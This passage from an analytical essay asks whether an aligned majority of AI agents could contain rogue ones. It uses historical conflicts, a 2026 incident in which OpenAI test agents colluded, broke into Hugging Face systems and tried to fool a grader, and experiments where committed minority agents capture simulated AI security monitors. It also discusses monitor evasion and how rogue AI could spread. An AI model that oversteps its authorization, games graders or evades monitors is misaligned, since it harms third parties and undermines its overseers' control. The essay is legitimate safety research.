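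Safeguards also interfered with the outside investigators' analysis of the transcripts inside OpenAI, until OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards. They describe this access as crucial. Most victims of an attack won't be working with the company that made the model, as these investigators were.

Christiano's argument requires that the majority be free to use the same methods as the rogue. Here the attackers had a model without safeguards, because OpenAI wanted to measure its full abilities, while Hugging Face could at first get only models that refused to help. The refusals slowed the study of the attack but probably did little harm, since Hugging Face doesn't suggest that they delayed its discovery. A refusal could do much more harm if defenders need a model's help to stop an attack that is still spreading.

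There is also a good argument for the safeguards, which Wijk and colleagues think would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions if OpenAI had left them on. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safety measures, and advises companies to test a capable model on their own machines before they need one.

### Whether better monitoring would have caught it

Before the incident, OpenAI used software to check models' chains of thought for signs of misbehavior, but it concentrated on agents that wrote code for its own staff and paid less attention to research tests such as ExploitGym. It has since expanded this monitoring. OpenAI says the system in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

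This is plausible, because the agents were remarkably open in their reasoning. OpenAI also tested safeguards from its commercial products. A second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. In early experiments, the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product reduced the tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level.

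But OpenAI did all these tests afterward, when it knew what to look for, and no outsider has checked them. The larger doubt is whether staff would act on an alarm. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, they received one, correctly traced it to the message board, and let the test continue. An extra day's warning in July would have helped only if the staff on call had been willing to stop an important test. OpenAI has since rewritten its procedures for such cases, at least acknowledging that its software wasn't the only thing that failed.

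### Rogue agents or poor security

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) presented the incident as AI models escaping and carrying out their own plot. Others thought this overstated the incident. Willison called it an "accidental attack". Hamiel wrote in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (2026) that people in cybersecurity were losing their minds and should put the incident in perspective. A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI hadn't known it was hacking, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that it "wasn't trying to break things".

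There is a strong case that this was mainly a security failure. OpenAI took a persistent model, turned off its safeguards, and gave it hacking tasks that may have been impossible. It also connected supposedly isolated agents to the same server, and restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over that server. One reader of a personal essay by one of the investigators (Cotra 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*) asked why OpenAI hadn't used a machine with no internet access. Another doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description of a system that might just be trying very hard to finish its task.

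However, the transcripts show that many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and few let this stop them. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Some agents also gave up their own chances of success to help the others, which trying hard to finish a task doesn't explain. A less sinister explanation is that they may have treated messages on the board as legitimate requests, because OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an approved tool.

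When OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the research model, it found that cheating and probing off-limits systems had become more common over time, and that both had sometimes earned the model a reward. Serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents had also risen sharply in one run. OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but these findings make the behavior look less accidental. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing.

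These agents were rogue actors in the same sense as guerrillas or hackers. Poor security let them attack Hugging Face, and their training probably explains why so many chose to. There is little evidence that they wanted freedom or power, which the word "rogue" can also suggest. They wanted access to more systems mainly because they hoped it would help them and their peers pass a test. They tried hard to mislead the automated grader but, as far as the investigators could tell, only rarely tried to mislead people.

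Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied. Cotra thinks that, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, the best agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Nobody can measure how close an incident comes to a takeover, though, and this group was far from hidden, since it crashed its own server. Her better argument is that the agents tried to fool a grader only because they thought one was in their way, and could have put the same effort into fooling people. OpenAI caught them partly because they were so conspicuous, and agents that expected people to stop them would have had a reason to be less conspicuous.

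## Experiments with misaligned minorities in groups of AI agents

The containment claim assumes that the aligned majority stays aligned while it deals with the rogue minority. The attack on Hugging Face couldn't test this, but since 2024 researchers have run experiments that come closer to doing so. They fill a group with ordinary AI agents, add some that never change their position, and observe the others. These experiments study persuasion, but a majority could also become outnumbered because misaligned AIs multiply faster, or fail to act together because it can't tell which messages to believe. There is some theory about both.

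### How large the minority has to be

The experiments with AI agents follow an earlier one with people. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members in random pairs named a pictured face at the same time. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

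The confederates failed in the five groups where they made up 21% or less, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, they won over at least 72%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference. Members remembered roughly their last dozen meetings and chose the name that seemed most likely to match, so enough confederates could get them to switch even if they didn't believe the new name was better. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure, and in their model the tipping point rises when people remember more meetings.

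Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play nearly the same game. Each group consisted of copies of one model, which chose between the letters Q and M. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn a letter that the whole group was using.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
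|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The tipping point depends heavily on the model and on which way the minority is pushing, and it is hard to predict from a single agent's behavior. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory picks M about 51% of the time, but all 40 groups of these agents that started without a convention settled on M, and groups that started with Q abandoned it without any push. Groups can also reverse their members' preferences. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Llama agents on their own preferred one word of a pair, while groups of six or more settled on the other.

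*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) found no takeovers. It measured how eight small models revise their confidence in a claim when they hear another agent's view, then used the measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. Stubborn agents that always rated the claim 95% likely to be true moved the group's average by at most 15 percentage points, and mostly just prevented agreement. This doesn't contradict the other results, because the stubborn agents never made up more than 10% of the group, well below the human tipping point, and nobody rewarded the agents for matching one another. The study does suggest that a minority may not be the main problem. With four of the eight models, groups talked themselves into believing false claims, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory, because each exchange nudged the agents slightly toward belief.

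### Whether the group recovers when the minority leaves

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied whether a minority's influence lasts after the minority is gone. They tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, mostly in groups of 50 copies of the same model. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of the other agents' opinions and states which opinion in the pair it supports. The agent has no memory and doesn't see its own previous answer.

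Its choice depends on what the others think and on what it would prefer anyway. Let m be the group's balance of opinion, which runs from −1 when everyone supports the second opinion to 1 when everyone supports the first. The chance that an agent supports the first is close to

P = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h how much it favors the first opinion. If h is 0.2, a 60–40 majority for the second opinion exactly cancels the agent's own preference.

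A group can get stuck on the opinion its members like less if β is above 1 and h is below a limit, which is about 0.27 when β is 2. Suppose 50 agents with β = 2 and h = 0.1 all start with their preferred opinion. The equations imply that about 15 stubborn agents can overturn it, and that the group will not return to it after they leave. If h is 0.3, it takes about 27, and the group returns to its preferred opinion once they leave. Stronger conformity makes the preferred opinion harder to overturn. With β at 3 and h at 0.1, the minority needs about 22 agents instead of 15. But the limit for h also rises to about 0.43, so even members with fairly strong preferences can get stuck.

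A group could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for GPT-5 mini. In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 regular ones, making up 41% of the total, and turned the group from supporting gender self-identification to supporting classification by biological sex. The regular agents kept the new position after the stubborn ones left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents, more than 80% of the total, had no lasting effect.

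De Marzo and colleagues say that in some cases a minority of fewer than 10% was enough to push a group away from its preferred opinion. By their equations, though, so few agents can do this only if the members barely prefer that opinion and follow the majority only loosely. Their more worrying point is that agents react to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more than its share can pass the tipping point even with too few members. Commanders in Afghanistan likewise reacted to the surrenders they had heard about.

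In this study, "misaligned" only means that a group holds a different opinion from the one it would have reached from an even start. Reasonable people support either side of most of the pairs of opinions tested, such as cats versus dogs. The agents had no information except each other's views, and the researchers turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or down to a minimum.

### A simulated security team

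In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B act as security monitors. They all see the same alert, about data leaving a network after a permissions change, and each must either escalate it to a human or dismiss it. They meet in pairs and remember their last five meetings. Each is told it will gain 100 points for matching its partner's choice and lose 50 for differing, which creates pressure to conform. After 15 rounds, the researchers replace some of the agents with committed ones that always dismiss the alert.

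Even without an attack, the groups behaved differently from single agents. Two of the alerts differed only in whether a minor log line was missing or had arrived late. A single agent dismissed the missing-line alert 39% of the time and the late-line alert 34% of the time. Groups dismissed them about 26% and 54% of the time, respectively.

The researchers used only the honest rounds to forecast the effect of an attack. From the logs they calculated g(d), the average chance that an agent dismisses the alert when it remembers d dismissals by its last five partners. If honest agents dismiss at rate m, and k of the 12 agents are committed, the chance that a given partner dismisses is roughly

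φ = [(12 − k)m + k] / 12.

This determines how often an agent remembers zero, one, two or more dismissals, and averaging g(d) over those cases gives a new dismissal rate. The forecast is the value of m for which this new rate equals m. With four committed agents, the forecast was 65.4% and the actual rate was 65.8%. At the forecast rate, φ is about 0.77, so an agent remembers an average of 3.8 dismissals out of five, compared with 2.7 in an honest group. The forecasts for two and five committed agents were also within one percentage point of the actual rates. Those for groups of 24 and 48 were within five points but consistently too high.

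This forecast is impressive, but it is only for the average. Capture was harder to predict. Magistrali and Shani count a group as captured when at least three quarters of its honest agents dismiss the alert for three rounds in a row. Four committed agents captured three of eight groups within 20 rounds, whereas simulations had suggested at least four. Six committed agents, half the team, captured all eight within 60 rounds. One of eight groups with no committed agents also met the definition, by chance.

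#### Removing the attackers

Unlike the groups that got stuck in De Marzo and colleagues' study, these groups mostly recovered. After a capture, the researchers replaced the committed agents with fresh ones, turned them honest or removed them. The average dismissal rate returned to about its old level in all three cases. Replacing the committed agents after 30 rounds worked about as well as replacing them after five. But when the researchers removed the committed agents, all four groups were captured again 48 to 56 rounds later. None of the other eight groups were, but four runs per method, followed for different lengths of time, are too few to show which method is best.

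The two studies most likely got different results because they used different models. De Marzo and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which always returned to its preferred opinion on the question of gender and sex, where Gemma groups got stuck. They found that larger models in the same family usually follow the majority more closely. Recovery in a group of small models is therefore weak evidence that groups of stronger models would recover. Magistrali and Shani tried to extend their forecasts to Qwen, Gemma and Phi models, but these nearly always gave the same answer to a given alert, so there was nothing to forecast.

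#### Sharing reasons

Honest agents might plausibly resist better if they could read each other's reasons. In a first test, three committed agents backed every dismissal with an expert-sounding argument. When the honest agents saw only one another's choices, their dismissal rate rose from 26% before the attack to 47%. When they also saw one another's one-sentence reasons, the rate fell from 43% to 41%, but sharing reasons had already raised it by 17 percentage points before the attack.

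A second test used six committed agents and the other borderline alert. It separated these effects by running each group with and without attackers. In some groups, random words of the same length replaced the honest agents' reasons.

| What honest agents saw | Dismissals without attackers | Dismissals with attackers | Groups captured under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 56% | 70% | 6 of 6 |
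| Choices and genuine reasons | 62% | 65% | 6 of 6 |
| Choices and random words | 37% | 51% | 1 of 6 |

Genuine reasons removed most of the attackers' influence, but the attackers still captured every group. The honest agents' own discussion had brought them most of the way to capture, and five of the six groups met the definition of capture even without attackers. A defense that makes agents harder to influence can therefore leave them closer to the wrong decision.

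A clear rule worked much better. In another version of the task, a written policy forbade the agents from dismissing any alert with a missing audit record. Six committed agents out of 12 still pushed for dismissal, but they captured no groups. The honest agents dismissed the alert only about 1% of the time, or 5% when the committed agents gave arguments.

### How much toy tasks can tell us

In all of these experiments, the honest majority had no way to expel a member, check a fact or report a suspicion, and nobody told them that some of their partners might be compromised. Real AI systems could give agents these abilities and warn them of the risk, so the experiments may exaggerate what a minority can do.

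They may also understate it, because the minority was a script that took the same position whatever happened. A capable misaligned AI could build trust first, wait for a good moment to act, or break a harmful plan into steps that look harmless. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger, so it would be a mistake to treat 10%, 25% or 41% as a safety threshold for deployed agents.

The differences between tasks are more informative than the percentages. Small minorities overturned a group's choice of meaningless letters, and larger ones shifted opinions and judgments about borderline alerts, but half the team could hardly get the others to go against an explicit rule. The experiments are good evidence that testing agents one at a time doesn't reveal how a group will behave, and that a minority can decide questions where the majority has almost no preference, but poor evidence that a majority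 would drop a constraint it holds firmly. However, the rule experiment used one small model and one rule, and in July 2026 most of the longer-standing agents on the message board joined the attack, although many recognized that it was outside their task.

### When misaligned AIs multiply faster

A misaligned minority doesn't have to persuade anyone if it can outgrow the majority. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models a population of AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant gives up a share x of its resources for humans. A misaligned variant gives up nothing, but monitors detect it with probability q and then take away a fraction σ of what it has. The aligned variant keeps 1 − x, while the misaligned one keeps 1 − σq on average. A rare misaligned variant therefore spreads if

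σq < x.

Suppose that aligned AIs give up 5% of their resources and that a misaligned AI loses half of its own when caught. Then x is 0.05 and σ is 0.5, so monitors have to catch more than 10% of misaligned AIs to keep them from spreading. If a misaligned AI loses all its resources when caught, monitors have to catch more than 5%. The required catch rate rises with the share of resources that aligned AIs give up. If they give up 30% and the penalty is still half, monitors have to catch more than 60%.

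A misaligned variant that starts at 1% of the population needs about 90 rounds of copying to reach half if monitors catch none of its copies, and about 440 if they catch 8%, just short of the target. Whether people have time to notice depends on how long a round takes, which for software could be very short.

The problem is worse if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, because misaligned monitors may not report their own kind. Mohseni assumes that the detection probability then falls to q₀(1 − z), where z is the misaligned share and q₀ is the probability when everyone is aligned. This creates a tipping point at

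z = 1 − x/(σq₀).

With x and σ as before and q₀ at 20%, misaligned variants die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more. With q₀ at 12%, still above the 10% target, they take over if they make up more than just 17%. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch.

All this follows from Mohseni's untested assumption that variants that keep more resources spread faster. Today, companies decide which AIs to copy. His model can allow for this, since it treats a developer retiring a bad AI as a penalty, but developers can retire only the AIs they recognize as bad. A misaligned AI that is useful and hides its aims might spread because customers like it.

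### When some members lie

A majority still has to agree on what to do, even if nobody converts its members or outgrows it. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. All the loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order.

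With three generals, one traitor can make agreement impossible. A lieutenant might hear "attack" from the commander, then hear from the other lieutenant that the order was "retreat". One of them is lying, but the lieutenant can't tell which. With four generals, each lieutenant can compare three reports and go with the majority. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f traitors, so a group of 1,000 can tolerate 333. If it has 400 traitors, the 600 loyal members are still a majority, but they can't be sure of acting together.

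The limit disappears if members can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, because a traitor can then no longer misreport what someone else said. Without signatures, the theorem also assumes that every message arrives, that every recipient knows who sent it, and that everyone notices when a message is missing. It guarantees agreement only among members who follow the procedure, so it offers no protection if the traitors persuade loyal members to change sides.

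The theorem assumes a fixed membership, which is a problem with AIs that can copy themselves. If a group has 667 loyal members and 333 traitors, and one traitor copies itself once, the group has 334 traitors among 1,001 members, but it would need 1,003 members to tolerate 334 traitors. *Permissionless Consensus* (2023) shows that if traitors can create new identities for free, limiting their share of the membership no longer helps. The limit has to apply to something scarce and costly, and for AIs the obvious candidate is computing power.

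The theorem holds even if the traitors' faults aren't independent, including when the traitors conspire. But independence greatly affects the chance that there will be at most 333 traitors. If 1,000 separately built AIs each have a 10% chance of being misaligned, about 100 of them will be, and the chance of more than 333 is negligible. If they are all copies of one model that has a 10% chance of being misaligned, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are traitors.

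## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below answers the five questions for each conflict and for the experiments with AI agents.

| Case | Resources | Detection and response | Coordination | First move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taliban, 2001–2021 | Two to three government soldiers per fighter, plus about $908 billion from the US | Enemy known throughout; 12 weeks to announce a plan against the final offensive | 51 coalition partners with separate rules; Taliban units followed simple ones | Chose where to attack, then kept the ground and weapons | Survived and prevailed |
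| Tamil Tigers, 1983–2009 | 16 soldiers per fighter in the last campaign | Enemy known, but supply ships hidden for years | Government united its effort only after 2005; Tigers split in 2004 | Swarm tactics worked at sea for over a decade | Serious damage; survived 26 years, then lost |
| September 11, 2001 | US intelligence budget about 900 times al-Qaeda's | 20 months of missed clues; 11 minutes to suspect the first hijacking | Agencies didn't share clues; hijackers made mistakes | Surprise lasted about 70 minutes | Serious damage; network survived but didn't prevail |
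| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | Perhaps 1,000 engineers against thousands of organizations | Almost two years to discover; months to expel | Each victim saw only part of the operation | Stolen passwords and keys outlasted the backdoor | Stole secrets from about 109 organizations |
| Conficker, 2008–2009 | One author or a small group against hundreds of volunteers | A day to notice; 83 days to announce a joint response | Defenders needed up to 110 registries | Over a million machines infected before defenders organized | Survived, did little damage |
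| NotPetya, 2017 | A military intelligence team against some of the world's largest companies | Noticed at once; six to eight hours to shut down Maersk's network | The worm needed none; defenders had no time for it | Most of Maersk's damage came within seven minutes | Serious damage |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | About 700 agents on computers that OpenAI owned | 68 days at OpenAI; two to three days at Hugging Face | Cheap for the agents at first, then conflicts | Stolen keys worked again on July 19 | Some damage, then shut down |
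| Experiments with AI groups | Committed agents made up from 2% to over 80% of a group | Members couldn't identify or expel anyone | Scripted agents needed none | The shift sometimes outlasted the agents that caused it | Changed many groups' choices, but hardly ever broke an explicit rule |

Resource ratios alone predict little in these cases. The Afghan Republic had the smallest advantage in soldiers and lost, while Sri Lanka won with a larger one. But American intelligence agencies outspent al-Qaeda by about 900 to 1 and still missed nineteen hijackers. The ratios also measure different things, soldiers in one case and budgets in another, so ranking the cases by them would be a mistake. The resources the richer side had already assigned to the particular opponent are often more informative. For example, the FBI's head of counterterrorism had two analysts studying the threat from bin Laden.

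### Finding the rogue

Superior resources usually helped only once the richer side knew where to use them. Sri Lanka's navy had sunk only a few of the Tigers' supply ships before informers and other intelligence led it to the whole fleet. Microsoft and other companies disabled the SolarWinds backdoor within days of its discovery, though the spies had been at work for almost two years. Early on July 20, 2026, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. The company could have done the same weeks earlier if it had understood what was happening.

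But finding the rogue was not always enough. The Afghan government always knew who its enemy was, but its commanders stopped expecting one another to fight. Maersk noticed NotPetya while the worm was still spreading, but had no time to stop it. OpenAI's staff traced the June 27 alarm to the agents' message board, misjudged what they had found, and let the test continue.

### What a late discovery costs

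A long detection lag is most dangerous when the rogue is growing. Suppose a rogue AI starts with 0.1% of the world's computing power. To reach 10%, its share must grow a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings. That would take about 66 days if the share doubled every ten days, but less than a week if it doubled daily.

A share can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%. A more realistic assumption is that the rogue's resources double while everyone else's stay constant, and reaching 10% then takes 6.8 doublings. If the majority is growing too, only the difference between their growth rates matters. If a rogue doubles every ten days and the majority doubles every twenty, the rogue's share grows as slowly as if it doubled every twenty days and the majority didn't grow.

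The next table applies this calculation to actual lags. It shows the share a rogue would have reached by the end of each lag if it had started at 0.1% and everyone else's resources had stayed constant.

| Lag | Length | Doubling every ten days | Doubling daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from break-in to cutoff | 44 to 67 hours | 0.1% | 0.4% to 0.7% |
| Median intrusion in 2025 | 14 days | 0.3% | 94% |
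| OpenAI, from the first note to the alert that ended the tests | 68 days | 10% | nearly all |
| Conficker, from first appearance to the working group | 83 days | 24% | nearly all |
| Median espionage case in 2025 | 122 days | 82% | nearly all |

At the slower rate, a defender as fast as the median company in Kutscher's figures would find the rogue while it was still tiny. At the faster rate, only Hugging Face's response would have come in time.

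Although the lags are real, the growth rates are hypothetical, and no rogue in these cases kept up such a pace. The OpenAI agents' message board grew from one agent to 53 in about three hours, doubling roughly every half hour. Growth then slowed to a little less than one doubling a day, and the board took about five days to reach 1,200 agents. Some of the later growth came from OpenAI, which launched more batches of agents on July 10 and 11, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (Wijk et al., 2026). The group was also gaining members rather than computing power, since each agent ran on an allowance that OpenAI had set.

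NotPetya's spread also slowed. At Merck, the second 10,000 machines took more than twice as long to infect as the first 10,000. Fast growth tends to slow as targets run out, so the arithmetic fits best in the early stage, when a rogue is also hardest to notice and easiest to stop.

### Who has to agree

Rogue groups had trouble coordinating too. The Tigers lost the east of Sri Lanka after a senior commander defected, and two of the September 11 hijackers lived in the United States under their real names. Among the OpenAI agents, the main organizer complained of "too many duplicate efforts". METR estimates that this agent's share of the assignments given out on the board fell from about 20% to about 5% by July 11, partly because it was less active and other large coordinators had appeared. It is hard to say how much this coordination helped. Together, the agents built tools that probably none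 of them would have built alone, but by July 13 they still had no general way to fool the grader.

The defenders' coordination depended more on having few separate authorities than on how many people were involved. On September 11 one official ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land, and they did so without incident. Sri Lanka's army coordinated better after it grew to more than 200,000 soldiers, because the government had given the army, navy and air force a joint command center. About 12,000 people worked for one company, Maersk, to rebuild its network. But when a few people from the CIA and the FBI met in June 2001, they failed to share what they knew about two future hijackers.

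Conficker is the best example, because the defenders' task stayed the same while the number of authorities grew. Piscitello records that the worm used five top-level domains in its first version, eight in its second and 110 in a later one. The later version generated about 450 addresses per domain each day, which a computer can easily block. The hard part was getting the organizations that ran the domains to agree. If each organization has a 99% chance of acting in time, independently of the others, there is a 97% chance that all three companies that ran the first version's domains will act in time. With 110 organizations, the chance falls to 33%.

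Piscitello sums up the problem as "scaling trust is hard". Most participants knew some of the others, but probably nobody knew everyone or could have listed everyone receiving information. Past cooperation also doesn't guarantee future cooperation. A security expert told him that people who break the rules in an emergency get some leeway the first time, but the stakes are higher the second time. The Rendon Group adds that cyber threats are growing faster than the number of capable people other defenders have vetted.

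The Conficker Working Group's size also caused some problems. Splitting into smaller teams eased those, but it would not have persuaded a registry to act without a court order.

### Surprise and what outlasts it

The side that moves first has the advantage of surprise, but only temporarily. That advantage lasted about 70 minutes on September 11 and more than a decade for the Tigers' swarms of boats.

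A rogue may be able to find a new surprise after the defender counters the first, though. OpenAI closed the agents' way into its server on July 5 and 6 and reported the flaw to the software's maker. By July 8 the agents had found a different flaw in the same software. Other attackers can probably find new flaws often too, since Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting new software flaws an average of seven days before a patch came out.

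Some of what a rogue actor gains while it has surprise remains useful long after the surprise is gone. A different OpenAI model could use the signing key that earlier agents had left behind to make itself a new administrator pass at any time, so it didn't need to keep a program running on the server, where staff might have found it. Criminals buy and sell this kind of access. Of the ransomware attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025, 30% started with an earlier break-in, often by another group, which was twice the share in 2024.

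Defenders can take back even lasting gains if they know about them. Hugging Face had canceled two of its stolen credentials before OpenAI realized its own agents had taken them. Captured ground helped the Taliban but eventually hurt the Tigers, because an army that holds territory is easier to find.

The experiments with AI groups give an exact condition for when a gain lasts. Suppose a committed minority raises an option's support by ten percentage points and then leaves. If the remaining agents respond by raising their own support by only nine points, the next response will be about eight, and the effect will fade. If they respond with eleven, the shift will keep growing without the minority, and the group may settle at a new level of support. The outcome depends on whether the response curve, which gives the agents' support for an option as a function of the support they see, ever has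 a slope above 1.

In De Marzo and colleagues' equation, the steepest slope equals β, so groups could get stuck only if β was above 1. Above 1, two groups with the same members and the same number of stubborn agents can hold opposite opinions, depending only on which side pushed them earlier. In Magistrali and Shani's security team, one more remembered dismissal raised an agent's chance of dismissing the alert by at most 18 percentage points. Each agent remembered five meetings, so the slope could be at most about 0.9, which fits the team's recovery. But the uncertainty range around 0.9 extends above 1, so even this team may have been at risk of getting stuck.

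### Many attempts

A rogue that can try again and again doesn't need good odds. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 1,000 independent attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The agents took about 17,600 actions during the attack on Hugging Face. Most failed, but together they opened a path (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). If every action had been an independent attempt, each would have needed less than about a one in 340,000 chance of success for Hugging Face to have a 95% chance of stopping them all. But many of the actions were steps in the same attempt, so the formula exaggerates the danger here.

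Independence is also unrealistic because attempts on the same target share its weaknesses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a certain flaw. If the flaw exists, each attempt has a 1% chance of exploiting it, and if it doesn't, every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is again 0.1%, but a thousand attempts succeed with a probability of only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the flaw doesn't exist. The danger rises again when many defenders use the same software, since a single flaw then exposes all of them.

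Attackers also learn from failure. On May 8 an OpenAI agent tried and failed to reach the internet by tricking the internal server into fetching pages for it. By May 26 other agents had succeeded with the same kind of trick, partly by using what they had told each other on the message board. Forlini quotes Hugging Face as saying that AI agents let an attacker test more paths and more quickly replace those that fail.

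However, failures can also alert the defender. Suppose that each failed attempt has a probability d of giving the rogue away, and that the defender then stops it for good. The rogue's chance of ever succeeding, however many times it tries, is

p / [p + (1 − p)d].

With p at 0.1% and d at 1%, this is about 9%. A defender that notices one failure in a hundred cuts the rogue's chance of success from 63% over a thousand attempts to about 9%, however many attempts it makes.

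This works only if the defender acts on what it notices. OpenAI failed to do so in June and early July. Hugging Face acted on the signals it saw, although a larger attack also leaves more evidence to sort through.

A careful rogue can also make its failures harder to notice. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that the agents issued destructive commands to the company's cloud services only as dry runs, which simulate an action without carrying it out. Carreira saw this as caution, but a rogue that wanted to cause damage could use dry runs to find out which commands would work before doing any harm.

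### Surviving, doing damage and prevailing

Surviving and doing damage are both common in these cases. The Taliban, al-Qaeda and Conficker survived, and the Tigers lasted 26 years. Only the Taliban prevailed. The larger datasets also suggest that prevailing is less common. Insurgents won 36% of the finished wars in RAND's count, and 10% of the terrorist groups that had ended without splintering won.

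This is likely because a rogue can usually prevail only if governments make concessions or commanders surrender, but it can do damage whatever they decide.

The damage a rogue did also depended on its goals. NotPetya's makers wanted destruction, and they caused far more in a few minutes than the OpenAI agents did in days. The modest losses in some of the other cases are therefore weak evidence that a rogue with the same access couldn't have done worse. None of these rogues killed millions of people, but as far as anyone knows, none had the means to.

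### The cases that nobody counts

Famous cases are a biased sample. People study the September 11 attacks because they succeeded, and have mostly forgotten plots that the police stopped in the first week. The table includes the AI incident because agents got into another company's servers. The rogue prevailed in only one of the seven conflicts, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how often rogues prevail in general.

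The larger datasets have the same problem in a milder form. The political scientist Janet Lewis explains in *How Insurgency Begins* that the standard databases omit several rebel groups that failed early. Correlates of War lists only one Ugandan rebel group that appeared after 1986, while a more detailed database lists seven. Lewis also collected data on 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. Only 32% of them are in the more detailed database, according to a review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, which helps run that database.

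The effect on success rates could be large. Suppose insurgents win 36% of the wars in a dataset, the dataset covers 32% of all rebel groups, and all the missing groups failed. The true success rate would then be 0.36 × 0.32, or about 12%. This is only an illustration, because RAND's wars and Lewis's groups are different samples. But RAND's count leaves out small rebellions, so it may miss an even larger share of the failures. According to the review, the most pressing problem for a new rebel group is controlling what civilians know and pass on. If so, many of the missing groups probably failed because the government found them early, when a richer side's advantage should matter most.

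In computer security, published figures can instead understate how often attackers succeed, because a spy who succeeds completely leaves no record, unlike a rebel group that takes power. But the figures also omit many unreported attempts that a firewall or an alert employee stopped. Nobody knows which omission is larger, so the published record could make intruders look more or less successful than they are.

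For AI systems, both kinds of omission are likely. A company that stops a misbehaving agent in its first minute may see no reason to announce it, and nobody can report an agent that hid successfully. A rogue success that ended civilization would also be missing, because nobody would be left to record it. The lack of such a case in history is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

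## How far human conflicts are a guide to conflict among AIs

Human rebels need food, sleep and recruits, while an AI needs only chips and electricity and can copy itself. Such differences limit what we can learn about AI from the historical cases, and they don't all favor the same side.

### Watching, waiting and cutting off supplies

AI defenders could monitor systems as fast as those systems run. In the earlier example of a million logins a day, the staff had time to check only about a tenth of the alerts. AI could check every alert, and if it always recognized a real intruder when it checked, it would usually catch one at the first login.

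AI defenders also wouldn't tire of a long war, but political leaders would still decide whether to keep paying for them. The American wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan ended mainly because political leaders decided to stop, rather than because soldiers were tired.

Control of supplies is probably a bigger advantage. The most capable AIs run on specialized chips in large data centers. A defender who knew where these chips were and who was using them could cut off a rogue AI's access to them, much as Sri Lanka's navy cut off the Tamil Tigers' supplies by sinking their supply ships. Data centers are much easier to find than ships at sea. But controlling the supply of chips doesn't help if the rogue AI is already running on the defender's own chips without the defender realizing it, as the OpenAI agents were, or if it can rent chips under a false name.

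### Copying, popular support and speed

A rogue AI is much harder to eliminate than a guerrilla army because it can copy itself, and a single surviving copy could start again once it found enough computing power. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three ways a government could fight a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would disable electronics over a wide area; a global internet shutdown; and specialized AI tools. The first two would do enormous damage to the majority, so it is much better to stop a rogue before it spreads.

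Insurgents usually depend on people who feed them, hide them and keep quiet, so a government can weaken them by winning those people over. A rogue AI that stole money and computing power wouldn't need anyone to believe in its cause. It would still need people to keep the power stations running, at least until robots could do it, but those people needn't know they were helping it.

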